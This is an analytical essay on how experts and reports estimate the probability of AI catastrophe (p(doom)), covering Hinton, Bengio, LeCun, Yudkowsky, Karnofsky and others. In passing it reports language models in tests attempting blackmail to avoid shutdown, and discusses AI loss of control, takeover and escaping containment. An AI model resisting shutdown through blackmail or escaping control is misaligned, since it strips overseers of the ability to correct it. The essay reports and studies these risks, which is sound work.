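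The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives percentages for things that have been counted, but its section on loss of control gives no probability. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. It reports that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, some experts find this implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe.

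The authors are open to forecasting. The same publication includes forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control, they list a lack of "uncertainty estimation" about how the relevant capabilities and tendencies will develop. They seem to think better estimates are still needed. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), similarly said that expert opinion could offer guidance in the absence of research on the risk, but couldn't replace it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) simply lists the likelihood of particular scenarios as outside its scope.

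The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), shows how informative a statement without numbers can be. It states that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out systems capable of escaping human control within the next several years, and that if progress is slower, such systems are unlikely in that time. Readers who don't know how fast progress will be at least know to watch its pace.

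Its summary of expert opinion is less helpful. It says that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that matters because of its severity. "Modest" could mean 1% or 20%, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the passage without clarifying the term.

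The two editions are also hard to compare. The 2025 edition described three groups of experts and gave a time frame of several years. The 2026 edition describes two groups, gives no time frame, and no longer separates out the experts who consider loss of control likely. Opinion may have shifted, or the change may only be an edit for length. If each edition had given even a rough range of expert estimates, readers could tell which.

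Some academics want a much more detailed description of the danger before anyone discusses how likely it is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down risk:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction name only "AI" as the hazard. In a common scenario, somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall points out that the virus is then the direct hazard, and that other sciences would have to determine whether such a virus is possible. If it is, someone might eventually make one without AI, which would be a reason to spend more on public health as well as to regulate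 AI. Similarly, he would ask social scientists, who can study how people have dominated one another, whether AI systems could dominate humanity.

Asking for established evidence seems fair when the danger would come about through something scientists already study. The request is harder to meet, as Benthall recognises, when the worry is that AI will do things no human could. No existing science covers that, so anyone who insists on such evidence will have to wait, possibly for a long time.

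### A mathematician who won't take a position

Gowers shows how someone can decline to give a number without avoiding the subject. His October 2026 post aims to explain where his reading has taken him, for people who are about where he recently was. He says he won't try to persuade anyone of a particular position because he is "far too uncertain about it to be able to do that".

He says he had always worried more about climate change, and that part of him had avoided thinking about AI because he feared what it might oblige him to do. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he asks, could he look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk? He admits that until recently he relied on first-layer arguments, meaning the objections people think of when they first consider a subject, which better-informed people have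 already answered. A percentage from him at that stage would have told readers very little, and his account of which arguments he has changed his mind about is probably more useful.

Even so, he can't avoid numbers completely. He calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives. This doesn't require a figure for the total risk, but the total must be at least 0.1% for a cut of that size to be possible. If it were 0.015%, eliminating it would save about 1.2 million lives in expectation. That would still be an enormous achievement, so his argument for doing the research survives. But he assumes the risk may be above one in a thousand, which some sceptics would dispute.

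### Whether declining hides an estimate

The figure of 0.015% comes from a remark by Narayanan and Kapoor. After a senior American official described her own p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they said that 15% was about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. Dividing 15% by 1,000 gives 0.015%, or roughly one in 6,700.

They were saying in passing where they would stop using a label, and they may not have meant the factor of a thousand literally, so it would be unfair to call this their p(doom). But it does show that they can place a threshold on the probability scale when they want to, and that they see an important difference between 15% and 0.015%. People who publish estimates are usually trying to communicate that sort of difference.

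In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend resilience, meaning steps taken now that would help society cope with whatever happens. Most of these steps, such as funding research, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems, would be worth taking whether the risk was high or low. A government can adopt them without estimating the probability of catastrophe, which is the best answer to the claim that every policy relies on an unstated estimate.

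The answer doesn't cover all of their advice. They also want governments to promote competition, including through open releases of AI models, and they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose such a policy brings a benefit B if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and does harm H if it doesn't, and call the probability of the bad case p. The policy is worth it in expectation only if:

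p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, the probability of the bad case has to be below 0.1% for the policy's expected benefit to exceed its expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation, because they think the benefit and the harm are as uncertain as the probability and that people's moral values affect both. That is a good reason not to trust the exact threshold, but the policy they recommend still makes sense only if the bad case is fairly unlikely.

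They say governments should pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That readiness often makes it safer to act without an estimate, but it helps less with open models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall them after release.

Declining to give a number can conceal a rough view of the risk, and it probably does for Narayanan and Kapoor, who appear to think the risk is low. They may not have a precise figure in mind, and by their own standards they shouldn't publish one if they do. But those standards should also apply to their verbal judgments, such as calling a danger "speculative" or a policy "unnecessary".

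### Whether uncertainty also counts against doing nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay on probabilities by confidently claiming that governments should not restrict AI development because such policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it.

They go from "we don't know" to "the state hasn't earned the right to restrict people". This is close to the fallacy Alexander accused Cowen of in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, but it is more defensible because they don't conclude that AI will be fine.

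They spend much of the essay on reasons why estimates might be too high, such as the possibility that people who already worry about AI are more inclined to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they concede that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, but leave them out mainly because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on the people calling for restrictions, who rely on high estimates. They would want the same scrutiny applied to low estimates if anyone used those to argue for limiting people's freedom.

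This justifies the word "unnecessary" if the word means that nobody has shown restrictions to be necessary. It doesn't support the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and needs its own evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* offers some, arguing that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products relying on the same model and sharing its flaws, as the world's Windows machines did when computer worms spread through them. It also argues that only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety work, and that society would be less prepared if somebody stole a model. These arguments are reasonable, but like the arguments for expecting a catastrophe, they have no reference class or tested model behind them.

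Who bears the burden of proof also depends on one's starting assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the freedom to develop AI as the default, so anyone who wants to limit it must justify the limits. Someone who starts from the public's right not to be exposed to a deadly risk would ask the developers to show that their systems are safe. A shortage of evidence favours the developers on the first view and the public on the second. Waiting for more evidence doesn't avoid the choice. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that if AI advances extremely fast and systems can hide their faults, there may not be enough time to prepare once the danger is clear.

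## Objections to p(doom) from people who do use probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify a probability of extinction from AI. Other critics of p(doom) are willing to use subjective probabilities, and many of them work on AI safety and think the danger is severe. They object that a single overall figure leaves out most of what a listener would want to know.

Yudkowsky is the best known of these critics, though some people assume he invented the term. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread in which he explains his objection. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when powerful AI will arrive) at parties, and that they started trading p(doom) instead just as they seemed to be listening.

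### Why Yudkowsky dislikes the number

Yudkowsky thinks a probability of doom should depend on what people do about the danger. He also points out that people with the same number may have very different ideas of what will happen. One person might say 20% because they think terrorists might use AI to design a virus, and another because they think AI systems might seize power. They would want to fund different research, but they couldn't tell that from each other's numbers.

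He also regards the figures as rough log-odds. On a log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds is an equal step, so going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 98% to 99%. He thinks that forcing an intuition into these terms may harm a person's own mind, and he avoids doing it himself. He adds that most people can't express such a number meaningfully because they have never had even elementary training in calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to outcomes. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

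Yudkowsky has long held a similar view. In 2008 he advised that people should usually not use non-numerical procedures to create what look like numerical probabilities. That advice is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than to Carlsmith's, and it is in slight tension with Yudkowsky's own p(doom) of over 95%.

One commenter on the thread asked for a longer defence of the claim that numbers make it harder to think, since they also make inconsistencies easier to spot. That seems fair, because the sceptic with the impossible cyberattack figures made a mistake that only numbers could expose, and Yudkowsky's thread has no comparable example of a number making someone's reasoning worse. His point about what people do is much stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it.

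### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they had shown that people could control it. A person's overall p(doom) then combines three other probabilities:

P(doom) = P(law) × P(doom | law) + P(no law) × P(doom | no law)

Ana and Ben both think the law has an even chance of passing and have a p(doom) of 20%, but they disagree about almost everything else.

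| | Chance the law passes | Risk if it passes | Risk if it fails | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Ben | 50% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Chloe | 50% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Dev | 90% | 2% | 38% | 5.6% |

Ana thinks the law would cut the risk by 36 percentage points, so she would make large sacrifices to get it passed. Ben thinks it would cut the risk by only two points, and he might reasonably vote against it if it would delay new medicines for years. Chloe also says 20%, but she believes the law would make a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by driving the research into secret military projects.

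Some people have a low p(doom) because they expect others to intervene, but a politician who heard their estimates might conclude that there was no need to. Suppose Ana and Dev agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much a proposed law would help. Dev's p(doom) is barely a quarter of Ana's because he expects the law to pass. One LessWrong writer describes meeting people who similarly have a low p(doom) because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down. The founder of 15.ai, whose estimate is under 1%, also expects people to keep finding ways to intervene.

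The conditional figures can mislead too. A law like this might be most likely to pass after a frightening accident, when the world may already be unusually dangerous. The risk could then be higher in worlds with the law than in worlds without it, even if the law helps. Legislators need to estimate what would happen if they passed the law in their present circumstances, which is harder.

Some people defend the unconditional figure by pointing out how little influence any one person has. A LessWrong commenter estimated that the difference between his best and worst possible choices would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. The unconditional figure is useful enough to someone in that position, much as a weather forecast is, but it is much less useful to a government or an AI company, whose own choices are a large part of what is being forecast.

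The LessWrong user who posted Yudkowsky's thread suggested at least separating the overall p(doom) from the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter objected that whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques of that time, so the conditional probability could greatly overstate the danger. He also expected listeners to mistake that probability for a forecast.

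A forecaster can state what the risk depends on without giving a number. Christiano, who has published some of the most detailed estimates in the field, did so when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects us to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that happens. "Could" is a hedge, but a policymaker can see from the statement what would have to change.

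### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky suggests that people compare views by asking each other for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. Either "none" or "a worldwide ban" would be an informative answer.

One commenter on the thread answered that if artificial general intelligence requires models far larger than today's, he would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China. If someone could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, he thinks there may be no workable policy. His answer shows that he thinks a lot depends on the cost of computing, which readers could not have learned from a p(doom) of, say, 70%.

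Other commenters found the question confusing. They wanted to know who would carry out the policy, since a treaty, a national regulation and a change of heart among the leading AI researchers are very different. Some also doubted that a policy could be both necessary and sufficient. If either of two policies would work alone, neither is necessary, so asking for a minimal sufficient policy would be clearer. Another commenter compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. He would instead have asked which policies best supported peace, and how.

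The commenters also disagreed about what it means to "prevent" extinction. Any realistic policy leaves some risk, and one commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that reduced it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another compared this to objecting when someone says a new hinge will fix a door, because it will only probably fix it. But people know roughly how well hinges work. Two people who agree completely about AI could name very different policies if one would accept a 10% chance of extinction and the other only 0.1%. To compare their answers, they would have to state the probability of extinction they would accept.

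The policy question is therefore a better way to learn how someone thinks, but it is harder to answer and the answers are harder to compare. People usually have at least a vague p(doom) already, but they may need days to work out a minimum policy.

### A badge of membership

Yudkowsky also complains that p(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Isaac King makes a fuller version of this argument in a 2024 post urging people to stop talking about p(doom). He finds the term ambiguous and thinks it has become a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a person belongs to. People who worry about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and some give a high number to show that they belong. Their opponents lump them together as "doomers", so one person's bad argument discredits them all.

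A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread has noticed that people on both sides sometimes recommend ignoring anyone whose p(doom) they think is too high or too low. If many people follow that advice, each group will hear less from anyone who might change its mind.

King would like people to get used to credences on uncontroversial subjects, for instance by saying there is a 60% chance they will come to a party. He thinks AI is the worst place to start, because most listeners find both explicit probabilities and the claim about extinction strange. He recommends describing the exact event to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" with everyone else.

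He calls all this speculation based on a lot of arguing on Twitter, and there is some evidence against him. A commenter on his post recalls that many people used to dismiss concern about human extinction as a kind of mathematical blackmail, in which a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number of future lives could justify any expense. The commenter thinks the debate changed because people emphasized that the probability wasn't tiny. Another comment argues that "bad things are likely" would probably reach an average person better than "bad things are 50% likely". Together, the comments support giving some idea of the size of the risk more than they support using percentages.

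The events of September 2026 don't settle the matter either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", almost exactly the phrase King had recommended. His post drew over 110 million views on X. According to Axios, the post became far more explosive when Hubinger backed Coxon and gave his own estimate of over 10%. But Hubinger leads a safety team at Anthropic and also wrote that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, so nobody can tell how much of the reaction was due to the percentage.

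### Shapira's one bit

Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his show for their p(doom), concedes that arguing over whether 30% or 70% was right would be a waste of a debate if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some say something like 0.1%, and others dispute whether the question makes sense. He thinks learning whether a guest is inside the range provides about one bit of information, and that it is the most important bit to start with.

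A yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests fell outside the range, the answer would provide 0.92 bits on average, so Shapira's estimate is about right. Whether that bit is as useful as he says depends on how well it explains the rest of a person's views.

His main example is a November 2025 debate on Shapira's show, Doom Debates, about banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for the ban. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, argued against it. After more than an hour, mostly about regulation, Shapira asked each for his p(doom). Tegmark said over 90%, and Ball said 0.01% "or something like that", which Shapira repeated as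 0.1%. In his recap in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira concluded that their policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities, and predicted that they would propose similar policies if they agreed on 25% or 40%.

The numbers clearly explain a lot, since someone who saw a 90% chance of humanity losing control of the world would accept a great deal of bad regulation to avoid it. However, Shapira had asked Ball about a world with no further regulation, and Tegmark explained that his figure applied only to such a world. Both probabilities were conditional on policy, as Yudkowsky asks, although people often quote them without the condition. Tegmark called himself quite optimistic, because he doesn't expect China to allow a race to build something nobody can control, and he sees growing concern among US security officials.

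The two men also gave probabilities for different events. Tegmark's was for losing control, while Ball's was for AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. Ball finds other bad outcomes far more plausible. He most fears a tyranny run by a few people who control the technology, and he thinks licensing AI could make that substantially more likely. His opposition to the ban therefore also depends on the probability of such a tyranny, which Shapira never asked him to put a number on.

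The exchange that followed was more informative than the figures. Ball suspected that no major AI company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known what it would do. They evidently disagree about whether a developer would recognise the danger in time. Shapira's question helped reveal this disagreement, so it is worth asking as long as the conversation continues after the answer.

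### What "10 to 90%" rules out

Some safety researchers give estimates that convey almost exactly Shapira's one bit of information. Karnofsky put the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 90%. According to lists of p(doom) figures, Jan Leike gave the same range in July 2023, while co-leading OpenAI's project to align superintelligence. The range excludes Yudkowsky's and Ball's estimates, but it includes odds from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of 81.

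Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that the highest estimates of p(doom) can be ruled out. He thinks there is more than a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Aligning roughly human-level systems could be extremely hard, but it could also be easy, and those systems could then help with more advanced ones. He considers three common reasons for thinking this hopeless, including the possibility that AI will become too powerful too quickly, and finds each less than 50% likely. The overall risk could still be high. If the three were independent, each had a 40% chance of being true, and any one would be fatal, the risk would be 78%.

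Karnofsky cares about the difference between 90% and near-certainty because it affects how much good people can do. If the chance of doom is 99%, work that doubles the odds of survival reduces that chance by only about one percentage point. If the chance is between 10% and 90%, the same work reduces it by between 5 and 17 points. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's range can therefore conclude that ordinary improvements in research, security and regulation are worth making, without knowing where in the range the truth lies.

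The range can also settle some decisions about spending. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1%, the whole range is on the same side of the threshold. "We can't rule it out" doesn't tell anyone that. But if a policy is worth its cost only when the risk is above 50%, a range of 10 to 90% is no more help than the word "plausible". In practice its lower end works like a number, and the rest is much closer to a hedge. (Philosophers have a formal theory of beliefs held as ranges, but it is doubtful that either man meant his figures so strictly.)

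A wide range may also leave out something the speaker is willing to say in words. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that his team's approach to alignment was "pretty likely" to work. The remark was about a research programme rather than the fate of humanity, but it suggests he leaned towards the optimistic half of his range. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has since been more specific. According to Wiblin, he gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity stays as reckless as it is now. That figure is in the middle of his old range, and it is conditional on human behaviour, as critics of p(doom) want.

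## Where Turing Award winners stand on giving a number

Geoffrey Hinton has offered a range even wider than Karnofsky's. In a broadcast interview covered by Fortune, he said the probability that AI takes control away from people is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly all the experts could agree on that. One exception is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who has put the risk of catastrophe below 0.01%.

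Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks that led to today's AI. They are the only winners of the award who appear in the usual lists of p(doom) figures. Their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so deferring to the most distinguished scientists does not settle how large the risk is. Other laureates have commented on the danger without giving an estimate.

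### Hinton's own impression and his public figure

Hinton said at a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, that his own impression was that the risk is over 50%. After weighing other people's views, he put it at 10 to 20%.

Someone's own impression is what they would believe based only on the evidence and arguments they had examined themselves. An all-things-considered estimate also treats the opinions of other informed people as evidence. A person can reasonably hold both. A doctor who thinks a mole is probably cancerous may become less sure after three equally good doctors say it isn't, even if she still can't find a mistake in her own reasoning.

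It is hard to tell from the two figures how much Hinton defers to others. Suppose his own view was exactly 50% and he combined it only with LeCun's 0.01%. To reach 15% by taking a weighted average of the probabilities, he would have to give LeCun's view 70% of the weight. If he averaged the log-odds instead, he would give it only 19%, because 0.01% is so extreme on that scale that even a small weight moves the average a lot. Hinton probably did nothing so formal, but his 15% could reflect either a lot of deference or a little.

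Which figure is more useful depends on how the listener will use it. A government that could consult only Hinton would want his all-things-considered estimate. A researcher who plans to average many experts' answers should ask for their own impressions, because otherwise some opinions will count several times. Suppose one scientist's own impression is 50% and another's is 2%. If each moves halfway towards the other, both will report 26%, and a listener will think that they independently agreed, when their own impressions differ by a factor of 25.

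News reports usually quote Hinton's 10 to 20% without mentioning the higher figure. People often cite the lower estimate because he is a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, but it partly reflects the opinions of people he disagrees with.

### A figure that moves around

Hinton has applied his estimate to several different outcomes and periods. According to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024), he told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe, in an interview about extinction within three decades. In a public conversation in July 2025, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

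In September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Evan Hubinger's estimate of an over 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Hinton said he wouldn't call it unreasonable but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *‘Really scary’*). According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also thought it would be foolish to say the chance was only 1%. Six weeks later, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in a headline as saying that he is not a doomer and thinks "there's a 1% chance it will destroy us".

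| Date | Hinton's figure | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Catastrophe or extinction | Three decades |
| July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Everyone dies | Ten years |
| October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | – |

The period gets shorter with each of the first three rows, so the opinion is less steady than it looks. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year and 10% over ten years about 1.05%, so someone who kept saying "10%" as the period shrank would have tripled their estimate of the yearly risk. Hinton does seem to have become more worried in this way. 凤凰网 reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years away or less.

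The 1% is harder to explain. It could fit with his usual figure if that figure is for AI taking control, the 1% is for AI then destroying humanity, and he thinks 5 to 10% of takeovers end in destruction. But the estimate he called reasonable in September was for AI killing everyone, and he rejected 1% in that same context. He may have changed his mind in six weeks or meant something narrower by "destroy us", or his estimate may be loose enough to vary by a factor of ten between conversations.

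He has never claimed that his number is more than a guess. He called it a "wild guess" in the interview that Fortune covered, and said the same on CNN in August 2026. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he told CNN that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. He agrees on this point with the academics who decline to give a number, although he gives one himself.

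Hinton's claim that nobody can make a sensible estimate is in some tension with his claim that 1% is foolish. His reason for the first is that people have never faced a technology that might soon be smarter than they are. He could defend the second by arguing that a figure as low as 1% requires knowing a lot about how such a technology will behave, though critics could answer that 10% requires knowledge too.

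### Where Bengio's 20% came from

Bengio gave his best-known figure in July 2023, when he told ABC News in Australia that he had got "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Unlike Hinton, he described some of the inputs to his estimate. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or humans using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

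Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, which is already above his answer. ABC listed them as only some of his inputs, so he presumably reduced the result for another reason, perhaps because an attack might fail or stop short of catastrophe. If the chance of an attack was 60%, the first two steps come to 30%, and the missing step would have to be about two thirds:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2

Bengio's inputs show that he was more worried about human-level AI than "20%" suggests. If catastrophe could come only from AI that reached human level within the decade, a 20% risk overall means a 40% risk once such AI exists. The calculation also leaves out AI that reaches human level after the decade. Someone who accepted the 40% and saw a further 30% chance of human-level AI arriving later would add 12 percentage points, for a total of 32%. Bengio's figure also includes people deliberately using AI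 as a weapon, so it is broader than Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only takeover.

Bengio's more recent arguments depend less on having the right number. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Someone can accept this without believing his 20%, or any other specific estimate, as long as they think the risk is at least 1%. The same kind of threshold argument makes it possible to use Karnofsky's wide range to make some decisions.

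Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives no probability for loss of control. As chair, he has to publish what more than 100 experts can accept, and they would be unlikely to agree on a percentage when he and LeCun can't. The omission therefore doesn't mean that he regrets his own figure.

In October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter about AI models that can hack. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories want an international body to set standards for containing such models and record containment failures. Those records might eventually help researchers estimate the probability of extinction. They would not be enough to calculate it, but they would replace a guess with data on how often AI systems escape their limits, which is one of the steps that could lead to extinction.

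### LeCun's near-zero

LeCun has stated a probability, as Hinton and Bengio have, although people sometimes describe him as simply dismissing the risk. In April 2024 he put it at less than 0.01%, a much more confident estimate than theirs.

He has given his reasons in many interviews. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and have little understanding of the physical world. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He expects engineers to give future systems safe goals and improve them gradually, much as they made jet engines reliable.

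Hinton disagrees about how harmless current systems are. According to Digital Watch's summary, he replied that language models already do worrying things, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The blackmail attempts are evidence against the idea that a system will resist human control only if somebody designs it to, though they happened in tests and don't show that a model would succeed outside them. LeCun's point about language models is mostly about timing. If he is right, the danger is delayed until someone invents a better kind of AI, which he is trying to do himself.

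These are serious arguments for a low estimate, but an estimate below 0.01% requires near-certainty that they work. The risk is at least:

P(the arguments fail) × P(catastrophe | the arguments fail)

Suppose LeCun thinks that if he is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the bottom of Hinton's public range. To keep his overall estimate below 0.01%, he has to be more than 99.9% sure that he is right. If he were only 99% sure, the possibility that he is wrong would by itself add 0.1%, ten times his limit. Few scientists could justify that much confidence in a forecast about machines that nobody has built, especially when their two co-winners have considered the same question and disagree.

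LeCun has also said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. That is 100 times lower than 0.01%, so LeCun's two remarks are compatible. Astronomers can support the asteroid figure by counting objects and craters, but no similar evidence supports the comparison with AI.

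### Laureates who don't give a figure

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which gives no probability, include Turing Award winners who offer estimates of AI risk and others who don't. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who has given numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Omitting a figure lets people who think the risk is 2% and people who think it is 50% sign the same statement without having to defend each other's estimates.

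Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist in Beijing, has also warned of the danger without giving a p(doom). In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Hinton, Bengio and others warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Interviewers may never have asked Yao or Barto for a number, so the lack of one doesn't show that either man opposes numerical estimates.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award with Barto, is the hardest to classify. He regards talk of doom as overblown but thinks AI will succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in 2025: nobody runs the world as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. He called the outcome inevitable and encouraged people to think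 of such AIs as humanity's offspring.

Sutton's p(doom) must be close to 100% if "doom" means that humans lose control of the future, but it is presumably low if "doom" means that the future turns out badly. Duvenaud's estimate similarly depended on the definition.

| Laureate | Year of award | Position on the risk | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2018 | Warns | 10–20%; own impression over 50% |
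| Yoshua Bengio | 2018 | Warns | About 20% in 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | 2018 | Dismisses it | Under 0.01% |
| Richard Sutton | 2024 | Expects AI to succeed humans, rejects "doom" | – |
| Andrew Barto | 2024 | Signed the 2023 statement | – |
| Martin Hellman | 2015 | Signed the 2023 statement | – |
| Andrew Yao | 2000 | Co-wrote the 2024 warning | – |

The more worried laureates in the table are not always more willing to give a number. LeCun is the least worried and gives the most extreme figure, while Yao and Barto have issued warnings without giving one. Seven people are too few to show what laureates in general believe, and these seven were included because they have spoken about the subject.

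### Huang's zero

The sharpest public attack on Hinton's number came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who has not won a Turing Award and has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Hong (2026) points out in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Nvidia makes the chips that run much of the AI industry, and that demand for AI has made it the world's most valuable company.

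In September 2026, Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called it irresponsible to predict that it would, and suspected that people who did so had ulterior motives. A few days later, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang replied, according to Scribner, adding that a claim doesn't become scientific just because a scientist makes it. He said such predictions do harm, for instance by making young people afraid to go to college.

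Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was wrong in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. But he was right that neural networks would work, which he insisted for decades when most of his colleagues had given up on them, and Nvidia has made much of its fortune from them.

Hinton and Huang disagree less about the evidence than their exchange suggests. Hinton had already told CNN that his figure was a wild guess, so Huang was right that no research produced it, but Huang's 0% had no research behind it either. Huang's figure also covers a much shorter period than most of Hinton's estimates, so a person could consistently think that the world is safe until 2030 and in serious danger by 2045. Taken literally, 0% would mean that no evidence could change Huang's mind, because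 multiplying odds of zero by anything still gives zero. He presumably meant that the chance is too small to matter, and he would need an argument for that.

According to Constantin, Hinton answered in an October interview with *The Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The bus comparison explains why Hinton isn't troubled by how rough his number is. Passengers would also stay off the bus at 5% or 1%, so it doesn't matter much which figure is correct. But people board real buses, which sometimes crash, because they know the risk is tiny. Hinton can therefore give up the 10%, but he still has to maintain that the chance of disaster is far higher than the risks people accept every day. That is a claim about probability, and Huang and LeCun both reject it. LeCun's own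 limit of one in 10,000 may still be too high to win the argument, because many people would refuse to board a bus with that chance of killing everyone on it.

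## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

Some people doubt that Hinton's 10% or LeCun's 0.01% describes anything, because an AI catastrophe would happen once or never. A bus company can work out how often its buses crash by counting crashes and journeys, but nobody can do that for such an event. Statisticians, philosophers and economists were arguing about this long before the debate over AI risk. They mostly agree on the rules for calculating with probabilities, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, but not on what a probability is.

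### Probability as a degree of belief

Subjective Bayesians think a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a one-off event can have one as easily as a die roll can. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed this view in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently by 1928. De Finetti wrote in 1931 that "objective probability never exists" (quoted in Dawid 2018, *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*). He meant that a probability is part of someone's description of the world rather than a feature of the world.

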